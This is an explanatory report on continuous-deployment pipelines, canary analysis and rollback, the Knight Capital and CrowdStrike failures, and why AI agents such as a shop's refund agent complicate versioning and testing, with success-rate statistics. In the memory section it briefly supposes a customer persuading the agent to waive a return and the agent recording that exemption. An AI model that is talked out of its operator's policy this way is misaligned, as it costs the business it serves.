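# Continuous-deployment testing and its limits for autonomous decision systems

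## How does a software release pipeline decide what reaches users?

Continuous deployment is the practice of releasing every software change that passes a set of automated checks, without a person approving each release. Teams use a deployment pipeline, a chain of automated steps that turns a programmer's edit into an installable package, tests the package and puts it into service. Before the early 2000s, people did most of that work by hand, and months or even years could pass between releases, according to O'Reilly's *Continuous Deployment*, a practitioner's handbook.

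Companies first built pipelines of this kind for websites and business programs, which mostly respond to requests. They now release other software in much the same way, including AI agents that issue refunds and programs that drive cars. A passed check may be worth less for software that acts than for software that only responds to requests.

### From commit to release candidate

Suppose a developer at an online shop changes how the price-lookup service rounds discounts. The developer then commits the change, which means recording it in version control, the shared history of the code. Farley (2007), in *The Deployment Pipeline*, proposed treating every commit as a possible release and sending it through a series of gates, each of which adds to the team's confidence. Humble and Farley (2010), in *Continuous Delivery*, developed this into the method that most later practice follows.

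The commit starts the first stage. A server compiles the code and runs unit tests, which check small pieces of it in isolation. For example, a test might call the rounding function with a price of 9.99 and a discount of 15% and check that it returns 8.49. If the tests pass, the server builds an artifact, the versioned package that the pipeline will test and later install. It saves the artifact in an artifact repository, and all later stages fetch it from there. Humble and Farley want this stage to finish in under five minutes, and in ten at most, because the developer is waiting for the result.

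Unit tests catch only some of the ways software can fail. Humble and Farley describe a project with about 80 developers and unit tests covering around 90% of the code. A tiny bug stopped the whole system from starting, and nobody noticed for three weeks. The developers ran the tests all day but hardly ever ran the application. Farley complained that unit tests can end up proving only that the program does what its developers intended, whether or not anybody needed it.

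The next stage runs acceptance tests. These install the artifact in an environment that resembles production (the live system that serves users) and check, end to end, that it behaves as the customer asked. They typically take an hour or two. Where the program depends on a system outside the team's control, such as a payment company's, the testers usually replace it with a stand-in that returns preset answers. An artifact that passes can move on to staging, a test environment that copies production, where people explore it by hand and measure how much load it can handle.

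All of this is artifact testing: checks on an artifact before it goes live, to find out whether it behaves as specified.

### Why teams build the package once

Humble and Farley advise strongly against rebuilding the program from source at each stage of the pipeline, as many older pipelines did. A later build may use a different version of the compiler or of an outside library, or different compiler settings, and they report having seen bugs from each of these sources reach production. A test result is evidence about the package that was tested, and it may not hold for a rebuilt one.

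The remedy is to build the artifact once, in the first stage, and promote that same file through the later stages. Many pipelines enforce this with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. They record the hash at the build and check it before each installation. Humble's *Patterns*, on the book's companion website, adds that when a deployment goes wrong, the team can rule out the package as the cause.

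The same package has to run on a developer's test machine and on the live servers, which use different databases and passwords. These differences must therefore be kept outside the package, in configuration that the installation script supplies and the fingerprint does not cover. Humble and Farley want configuration under version control as well, and *Continuous Delivery Workshop*, by Humble, Fowler and colleagues, defines the pipeline as feedback on every change to code, infrastructure or configuration. A team that falls short of this full discipline can follow build-once promotion exactly and still let settings and data reach users through a less careful process.

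### The last button

If the new rounding code passes every test, it goes to the deployment gate, which is the rule or person that decides whether a tested version goes live, where, and for how many users.

The main difference in how teams run this gate is that under continuous delivery, the team keeps its software ready to go live at any time and a person chooses when to release it, while under continuous deployment, every version that passes goes live automatically. According to Humble's *Continuous Delivery vs Continuous Deployment* (2010), a team is doing continuous delivery if it could switch to continuous deployment at will. To make that switch, according to O'Reilly's handbook, a team that already has the rest in place usually needs only to delete a "pause" instruction from its pipeline.

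The argument for removing the manual approval step is that waiting makes releases larger and riskier. While a version sits in staging awaiting approval, more commits pile up, and the team then releases them all together. When a larger release breaks, there is more code to search for the cause. But Humble lists products for which releasing every good build makes no sense, such as devices whose software has to change in step with their hardware, or packaged programs whose maker would have to support dozens of versions at once. Humble insists that teams hold back a release only for business reasons, and places a lot of trust in tests to have already resolved any doubt about whether the software works.

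"Going live" can take two steps, first installing the new code and then turning it on for users. A feature flag, or feature toggle, is a setting that a running program reads to choose between two paths through its code. The shop can install the new rounding code on all its servers on Tuesday with the flag off, and every customer will still see the old prices. On Thursday a manager turns the flag on for staff, and the following week for everyone. In *Patterns*, Humble describes the aim as separating the technical decision to deploy from the business decision to launch. Teams can also widen the audience by other means. *Continuous Delivery*, an article on the developer Martin Fowler's website that shares the book's title, describes a retailer that gave its new online system first to employees, then to invited premium customers, then to everybody.

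Feature flags make it easy to turn a feature off quickly. With a flag, the artifact contains two versions of the program, and a setting outside the artifact determines which one a customer gets.

### Two questions with different evidence

Artifact testing checks whether a version works, while the deployment gate determines whether it should go live now and for which users. O'Reilly's handbook draws nearly the same distinction between continuous delivery, which automates "Is my change deployable?", and continuous deployment, which automates "Shall I deploy now?"

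Even if code works correctly, the team must still decide whether to release it now and to which users. A shop's new rounding code may be flawless, but the shop may still be wise to hold it back on the busiest shopping day of the year, or to withhold it from customers of a partner whose systems expect the old figures. Beyond the test results, the team needs to know what live traffic looks like today, which machines will receive the new version, what the rest of the system is doing, and how hard the release would be to reverse. Continuous deployment makes it easy to confuse whether code works with whether to release it, because passing the tests is most of what a change needs to go live.

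Experience suggests that a pipeline needs a separate check on how a release behaves in production. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, reports that new programs or new configuration trigger most of Google's incidents. Those changes had typically been tested, but a test environment never quite matches production, and no test suite covers every case.

### Judging a canary

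A software release pipeline usually uses a canary release, running a new version for a small share of traffic and comparing it with the old one before extending it to more users. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground because gas affected the birds first.

Google's worked example is a simple web service of the price-lookup kind, with a new version so faulty that it fails 20% of requests. Install it everywhere and a fifth of all requests fail. Send it only 5% of the traffic and the damage is

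0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01,

an overall error rate of 1%.

Whether 1% is tolerable depends on the error budget, the amount of failure that a service may have in a given period before it misses its reliability target. Say the shop promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days. Its budget is then 0.1% of the month's requests, which at steady traffic equals 0.72 hours of complete failure. Say also that the engineers need one hour to notice the fault and withdraw the version. The full release burns 0.20 hours' worth of failure, about 28% of the month's budget. The canary burns 0.01, or 1.4%. (The target and the hour are invented for illustration; the proportionality is Google's.)

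Google's engineers acknowledge that the model has flaws. It assumes that traffic is even and that people detect the fault equally fast with or without a canary. A footnote also limits the model to availability, which excludes incidents such as data leaks. This is a large exception because the harm from a leak doesn't shrink with the canary's share of traffic. A failed price lookup delays one customer by a few seconds, so a twentieth of the failures does a twentieth of the harm, but leaking the customer database through the canary does as much harm as leaking it through a full release.

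The low overall error rate can also make the problem harder to notice. Errors across the whole service are at 1%, which may look like ordinary noise. The problem becomes obvious only when the monitoring system splits the figures by version, showing 20% errors on the canary and almost none on the rest.

Choosing what to measure takes more thought than the arithmetic. For the sample service, Google's engineers would monitor error codes and response time, because both affect customers. They would leave out processor load, which can rise without affecting anyone. Even error codes can mislead, since a mistyped link on a popular forum causes more "page not found" errors that have nothing to do with the new version. The engineers advise ranking possible metrics by how well they reflect problems a user would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. Each metric also needs a definition of acceptable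 behaviour that is strict enough to catch bad versions but not so strict that good versions fail and people learn to ignore the alarm.

The canary's figures mean little alone, so the team compares them with those of a control group, the part of the service running the old version at the same moment. Comparing them with figures from before the release is riskier, because traffic changes more over time than most releases change it. For example, a version released on a Monday would have its working-day figures compared with a weekend's. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for the release tool Spinnaker, advises against using the existing production servers as the control. It recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version alongside the canary, of the same size and with the same kind of traffic. Servers that have been running for days have stored recent answers and so respond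 faster, which could make a good new version look slow.

Spinnaker's suggested starting configuration is a three-hour canary, split into three one-hour runs that each receive a score. With the suggested thresholds, a score under 75 fails the canary immediately, and the last run must reach 95. Teams can mark a metric such as the error rate as critical, so that a bad reading there sets the whole score to zero. Otherwise, a group of healthy metrics can mask a failing one. The tool needs at least 50 readings of each metric for its statistics to work.

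A three-hour canary is too long for some teams. Google's engineers strongly recommend running only one canary at a time, so a team that releases 20 times a day would need 60 hours of canary time each day. A team can run a shorter canary when traffic is heavy and requests are similar, but a short canary run at a quiet hour will miss faults that appear only at peak load. A common compromise is to run the canary in steps. The first step covers very few users and checks only for crashes and failed requests, and later steps add more users and subtler measurements.

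*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared system at Google that, at the time, automatically evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. The service does not change production itself. A separate rollout tool installs the canary, requests a verdict, receives PASS, FAIL or NONE (if the data could not be obtained), and acts on the result. The service needs at least five minutes of data. It runs several checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and a single failed check normally fails the whole evaluation. Its designers deliberately left out a confidence score because each rollout tool would have needed its own rule for acting on it.

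The service checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the old version, so a bad new version passes if the old one is equally bad. The service also learns what is normal for each program from past releases. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that if a team keeps retrying a release that fails for good reason, the service can come to treat the dangerous behaviour as normal and stop flagging it. They also report incidents in which people disregarded a failed canary and pushed a broken version anyway, so the check protects users only when people act on its result.

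The two engineers write that the service has likely prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a formal review, and that groups at Google that don't use it have noticeably more such reviews. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes from a controlled comparison, and groups that adopt a safety tool early may be more careful in other ways. The team considered an experiment that would let a sample of failed canaries through to see what happened, but judged that the results would be too noisy to interpret.

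### Full release and the way back

If the canary passes, the rollout tool installs the new version on the remaining servers. If it fails, or if problems appear later, the team restores the previous version, which is called a rollback.

Humble and Farley recommend keeping the old version installed and ready for a while after each release, so that the team can return to it by redirecting traffic. If that isn't possible, they recommend redeploying the last good artifact from the repository with the same scripts used for every other deployment, because a special emergency procedure would get little practice and would probably fail when needed. They write that releases are "essentially without risk" when a team can return to the old version like this, since the worst outcome is a serious bug that users see until that version is restored.

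They qualify this a few pages later. The hard part of a rollback is usually the data. If the new price service has been writing discounts to the database in a new format all afternoon, the old version may not be able to read them. Rollback restores the old program, but whatever the new one did in the meantime remains unless somebody undoes it separately. They concede that for some systems, making a release completely reversible costs too much.

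### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The main public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Knight Capital had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller pieces and sends them to the exchanges. The code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August 2012. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight's staff installed the new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed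 one. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

The flag now started the new function on seven servers, but it still started Power Peg on the eighth. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, and it had not retested Power Peg afterward. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders even after the customers' orders were filled, and 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

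According to the SEC, the seven servers that had the new code processed their orders correctly. The fault was in the installation, which missed one machine. More testing of the code would not have revealed this, but the SEC judged that a simple double-check could have caught it.

Knight nominally had several of the safeguards described above. It released the code in stages, but the exchange's programme had not yet opened, so presumably no live orders carried the flag until the morning it did. Before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. The old version was no longer safe with the new setting, so orders with the flag, which kept arriving, now started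 Power Peg on those servers too. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, as the SEC (2013) announced.

CrowdStrike's failure of July 2024 is a more mixed case, because the company released two kinds of update differently. Its security software includes a "sensor" that runs deep inside the Windows operating system on customers' computers. CrowdStrike updates both the sensor program and "Rapid Response Content", which is data describing suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a new sensor version went through automated and manual testing, then to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, though customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Rapid Response Content went through an automatic validator and then to customers, with no staged release.

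At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a piece of content that crashed the Windows computers it reached. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for this type of content listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch had been harmless since the spring because every test and every earlier piece of content had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read that input. The July content was the first to require a specific value there. It passed the validator, whose developers had expected the sensor to supply 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

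CrowdStrike withdrew the content after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had by then affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, though many belonged to businesses that run critical services. The withdrawal protected machines that came online later but did not fix those that had already crashed, so Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

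The automated tests for this content type missed the fault because none of their 12 fixed cases had a real value in the 21st field. The fault then crashed millions of computers because there was no gate to limit the release. A canary release to a few thousand machines would very probably have revealed the problem within minutes, since crashes are easy to detect. CrowdStrike has since added canary testing and successive rings of customers for this content, with a waiting period at each ring, and lets customers decide when and where they take it.

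Both failures came from parts of the release that build-once promotion does not cover. At Knight, these were a reused flag and a list of servers. At CrowdStrike, it was content that the company described as configuration data, not code, but that still crashed computers.

### A price lookup and a refund

Knight's router also differed from the shop's price service because its orders changed the market in which it was trading. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades that morning made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

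An autonomous decision system chooses actions that change the situation it will face next. Many of the newest are agents, which are built on a language model and act through software tools. A shop's price service, by contrast, is ordinary request-answering software. When a customer asks what a kettle costs, it answers £30, and the next request, from somebody else, would have been the same whatever the answer was. If the shop installs an agent to handle complaints, the agent might read a customer's message, look up the order and refund £30. The shop then has less money, the order has a new status, and the customer may write back to ask for the postage as well or tell friends how easy it was. The agent will face these consequences of its refund later.

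The line is not perfectly sharp. Google's engineers note that even in an ordinary service, a canary's response can change the same user's next request, which may then go to the control group and distort the comparison. This is a minor problem for a price lookup, but the refund agent is meant to change what happens next.

### What the pipeline takes for granted

For the price service, six assumptions hold well enough that engineers seldom need to state them:

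- The artifact is fixed. What runs for users is the package that went through the tests, with settings that the team also controls.
- Tests are repeatable. The same version gives the same result on the same input, so one pass is informative; a language model may answer differently each time.
- Inputs do not depend on outputs. Yesterday's requests are a fair sample of what the new version will face, whatever it answers.
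- Testing is harmless. A test lookup costs nothing. Google's engineers already warn that artificial traffic on a billing system could charge real customers.
- Faults show up quickly, as errors or delays that a monitoring system can count within the minutes or hours that a canary lasts.
- Releases are reversible. Putting the old version back ends the harm, which is roughly true of a wrong price on a screen and false of a refund already paid.

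## What counts as a version of an AI agent?

The shop's refund agent is already hard to treat as a fixed artifact. The pipeline can build the agent's package once, fingerprint it and install the same file on every server. But that package may be little more than a program that passes a customer's message to a language model and carries out the tool calls the model returns. The model usually runs on another company's computers, and much of what determines whether the customer gets £30 is outside the package.

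### What shapes the agent's behaviour

A version of an AI agent consists of at least eight things. The model's weights are the numbers set during training. The system prompt is the standing instruction that the shop sends with every conversation. A tool definition gives a tool's name, its inputs and a description of when to use it, all of which the model receives as text. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use, and up to what amount. The version also includes any documents the agent can look up, such as the returns policy, and its notes on past conversations, called memory. Serving software runs the model on the supplier's machines, and outside services, such as the payment company's, carry out the agent's requests.

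| Component | Who can change it | Does the change normally pass through the shop's pipeline? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The supplier, or the shop by choosing another model | Only if the shop makes the switch itself |
| System prompt | The shop's developers, and often its support managers | Yes if it sits with the code, no if staff edit it in a web console |
| Tool definitions | The shop for its own tools, other companies for theirs | Only for the shop's own tools |
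| Permissions | The shop's administrators, and the payment company for its account limits | Seldom |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who edits the returns policy or the help pages | No |
| Stored memory | The agent, and indirectly the customers it talks to | No |
| Serving software | The supplier | No |
| Outside services | The companies that run them | No |

An organization that runs an openly published model on its own servers gains control of the weights and the serving software, at some expense. The other rows of the table do not change.

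Changes that the shop misses may matter even if they are small. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gave an early explanation, under the name "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned system mixes its inputs together, so altering one can change how much the system relies on all the others. Even a correction can do damage. If a model has learned to adjust for a signal that always reads too high, and another team fixes the signal without announcing it, the model keeps adjusting for an error that no longer exists.

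The Google engineers were writing about prediction models that learn from their inputs. Their argument does not apply exactly to agents, whose weights stay the same when somebody edits a help page. But a language model receives its prompt, tool definitions, documents and notes as one text, and a change to one line can alter its response to the rest. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives a small example. When the company launched a web-search tool, its Claude model kept adding "2025" to searches, which skewed the results. The engineers steered Claude away from this by improving the tool's description.

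### A new description for the refund tool

Suppose the payment company hosts the tool that pays refunds, and the agent fetches the tool's definition at the start of each conversation. The description reads "Refund an order that arrived damaged or not at all." The company then rewords it to "Refund an order when the customer is dissatisfied." The tool's underlying function has not changed, but the agent begins refunding people who changed their minds.

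Nobody at the shop has committed anything, so the pipeline doesn't start and no tests run. A pipeline designed for agents wouldn't start either. The one described in *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, starts from code, prompts, configurations and evaluation datasets, and the shop has changed none of them.

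Now suppose a developer commits an unrelated change on Wednesday. The unit tests pass because they call the shop's own code with an order number and an amount. The acceptance tests also pass because they replace the payment company with a stand-in that still supplies the old description. The canary gets the new description, but so does the control group, because both fetch it from the payment company. Refunds rise equally in both, so the comparison shows no difference. To find the problem, the shop would have to send sample complaints to the agent with the live tool definition and check who gets a refund, even when no commit triggers the test.

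The same tests do not run if the supplier replaces the model. Many suppliers offer an alias, a name that points to whichever model is newest. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company moved its "chat-latest" alias to a new model in June, August and October 2026, and each time recommended other models for production use. Microsoft, which rents out OpenAI's models through its cloud, lets customers move to each new default version automatically, move only when the current version expires, or stay until the model retires and the agent stops working. With automatic upgrades, the model behind the shop's deployment changes with at least two weeks' notice, but the deployment's name stays the same.

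A newer model can be better overall but worse with a particular tool. In *Better Models* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher investigated a fault in the file-editing tool of Pi, a coding agent. Two new Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields such as "requireUnique" to their tool calls, which Pi then rejected. Older Claude models did not do this. Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when Ronacher continued one user's recorded session, but a fresh one-line request to edit a file never reproduced the fault. A quick check after switching models would therefore have missed it. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models with its own coding program, which tolerates such mistakes, though he is guessing about a closed system. Whatever the cause, a team has to test a model and its tool definitions together.

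### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

A supplier can also change an agent's behaviour without replacing the model, and without meaning to. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults in the software and settings that serve Claude made its answers worse in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, a router began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer conversations. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. This unintentionally raised the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Some were affected much more because the router tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

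On 25 August, Anthropic installed a wrong setting on one type of server. Some English answers then contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that picks each next word and removed an older workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, and the server sometimes left out the most probable next word. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests that either fault affected.

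Anthropic tests such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and small canary groups. The tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still reach the right answer to a test question. The evaluations were also noisy. Symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change. Anthropic has since written more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on its live systems, where a routing fault would show up.

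A shop using Sonnet 4 that month would have had the same code, prompt, model name and weights throughout, and it could not have explained the worse answers from its own records.

OpenAI's Codex team looked into similar complaints about its coding agent that autumn. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no single large cause. It found slightly worse results on some older hardware, which it retired, and a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. It removed over 60 feature flags to reduce the number of possible causes. It also compared the raw input reaching the model across several months and found that a software change had added two line breaks around the list of tools. The team concluded that the line breaks were harmless.

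### Identical requests, different answers

Even on healthy servers, the same agent can give different answers to the same message. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text.

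In practice, the same model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at that setting. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

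The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers matters:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Traffic can therefore change the last digits of the probabilities. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is more probable, and two responses to the same prompt then diverge. Thinking Machines points out that a server produces the same outputs when it receives exactly the same set of requests, which counts against many engineers' earlier explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

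The company rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation.

For the refund agent, the near-tie could be between paying and asking for a photograph, which matters much more than how a model phrases Feynman's birthplace. The shop cannot install the fix on a model it rents, and it may not be able to set the temperature to zero either. OpenAI, for example, does not let customers set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. A single passed test is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave, even if nobody has changed anything.

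### What a team can pin

The shop can at least pin its model by naming an exact version instead of an alias. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights or configuration behind a model's identifier. It also warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally alters behaviour slightly. Two of the 2025 faults arose in routing and sampling.

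Improvements can arrive in the same way. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded the models' image understanding and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If a shop had adjusted its prompt until the faulty model correctly judged photographs of broken kettles, the fix might make its agent too strict or too generous, much as Sculley and colleagues warned.

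Pins also expire. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name, and customers who use it will have to change models by then. OpenAI also scheduled its hosted evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026, so some customers have had to move their tests as well.

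Prompts are easier to control because the shop writes them. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* warns against treating prompt changes as low-risk just because they involve no code. It recommends versioning prompts, tool permissions and decision boundaries, marking one configuration as known to be good, and being able to restore it within five minutes. The shop can treat its returns policy the same way if the support staff are willing to wait for the tests.

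Versioning makes a bad prompt easy to reverse, but somebody still has to notice the problem. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained, the engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* commits the company to running a broad set of evaluations for every change to that prompt.

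For tools that other companies host, the shop can save each definition and raise an alarm when the live one differs. This would have caught the payment company's new wording, but it would miss a change in what the tool does if the definition stayed the same, for example if the company started paying refunds as store credit. The shop also has to keep comparing definitions during a conversation, because since 30 October 2026 OpenAI has let developers replace an agent's whole tool list mid-session on its hosted agent service.

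Re-testing after a supplier makes a change works only if the supplier announces it, and in August 2025 Anthropic itself did not know about the faults. The shop could instead run its test conversations every day. That would probably reveal a new model behind an alias, but it could easily miss smaller faults. If the shop ran 200 one-message tests a day, a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect one or two of them.

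### Memory and outside services

Memory is harder to hold fixed, and AWS leaves it off its list of things to version. For example, a customer might persuade the agent in March to refund a kettle without requiring its return, and the agent might save a note that this customer doesn't have to send goods back. In June, the same code, model and prompt would then produce a refund that did not occur in any test, because no test account contains such a note.

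The software that manages an agent's working memory can fail too. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it would clear old reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

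A team can copy the live memory each night and test the agent against the copy. Sculley and colleagues described a similar remedy for unstable inputs, in which a team keeps using a frozen copy until somebody has checked the new one. They noted that frozen copies go stale and that maintaining several versions takes extra work. If a team froze the memory that customers rely on, the agent would forget every conversation since the last check. A copy made only for testing is out of date by the next morning, and it puts customers' private messages into the test system.

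The shop cannot copy or freeze the outside services. If the courier starts marking parcels as "delivered" when they reach a collection point, the agent may begin refusing refunds to people who have received nothing. The shop can log the courier's replies, which helps it find the cause afterwards. Version 14 of the agent identifies only the parts the shop could hold fixed, so a test result for version 14 also depends on how the other parts behaved that day.

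## How can a gate judge a system that behaves differently on each run?

The shop's rounding test needs to run only once, because the function will keep returning 8.49 until somebody changes the code. But the refund agent may refund a broken kettle on one run and ask for a photograph on the next.

An agent that handles the broken kettle correctly 95% of the time will probably pass a single test, but one that does so half the time still has an even chance of passing. If the team reruns failed tests until they pass, the second agent will soon go live as well.

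### From a pass to a success rate

A gate can run the test many times and estimate how often the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeds on 45 of 50 runs, the best estimate is 90%, but the true rate could easily be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range for it. If the 50 runs were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

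| Successful runs | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 21% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

These figures use the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works reasonably well for small samples. Even an agent that passes 20 times out of 20 may still fail about one customer in six.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same few complaints are not independent evidence about complaints in general. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The researchers wrote 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, and ran each model 20 times on each task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of its 10,140 runs. If the runs had all been independent, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the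 estimate) would have been about 0.5 percentage points. The researchers reported 1.9 points, because runs of the same task tend to turn out the same way. A shop that wants a better estimate for its customers as a whole has to write more test complaints as well as repeat the ones it has.

### At least once, or every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two easily confused measures. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits code generation, where a programmer can produce ten attempts, test them and keep one that works. The shop can't do this with refunds, because the first attempt already moves the money. For such work, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

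For an agent that succeeds on 90% of independent runs, the two measures at k = 8 are

pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 99.999999%

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

To estimate pass^k for one task from n runs with c successes, the researchers count the ways of choosing k runs and find the share in which every chosen run succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 2, this is 36/45, or 80%. They then average over all tasks.

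The τ-bench benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its chance of solving a task eight times in a row was about 25%.

Newer models still show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 66.5% on one run to 47.5% on all 20, and that of the open-weight model Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks but succeeded on all 20 runs for only 10.9%.

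A shop needs to know how an agent's failures are spread across tasks, which its average success rate doesn't show. Opus 5 succeeded on every run of nearly half the tasks and averaged about 36% on the rest. With the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. The shop could use Opus 5 if it could recognise the difficult complaints and send them to its staff. Qwen sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on almost four-fifths of the tasks, so the shop would find it much harder to tell which complaints need staff.

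The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two systems. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each engineering task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But Astra earned full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks, and Opus 5.5 for 9. A programmer who can check several attempts and discard the bad ones would prefer Opus 5.5, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right has reason to prefer Astra.

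AI agents' consistency has improved less than their ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. It scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and three out of five give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the outcome is the same every time, so a gate has to use this score together with the success rate. Scores remained low across all models, even with the temperature set to zero wherever the supplier allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

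Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and many models did worse, even though most models coped well with deliberately broken tools. If the shop's test customer always writes "my kettle arrived broken", the estimated success rate may not hold for customers who write "the kettle you sent is smashed".

### How many runs a regression check needs

A deployment gate usually only has to determine whether the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old refund agent succeeds 95% of the time and the shop wants to know if a new prompt has lowered this to 90%, which would double the number of mishandled complaints.

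The shop has to choose two error rates. It might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, in which the gate reports a difference between two equally good versions. It might also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. The number of runs for each version is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430.

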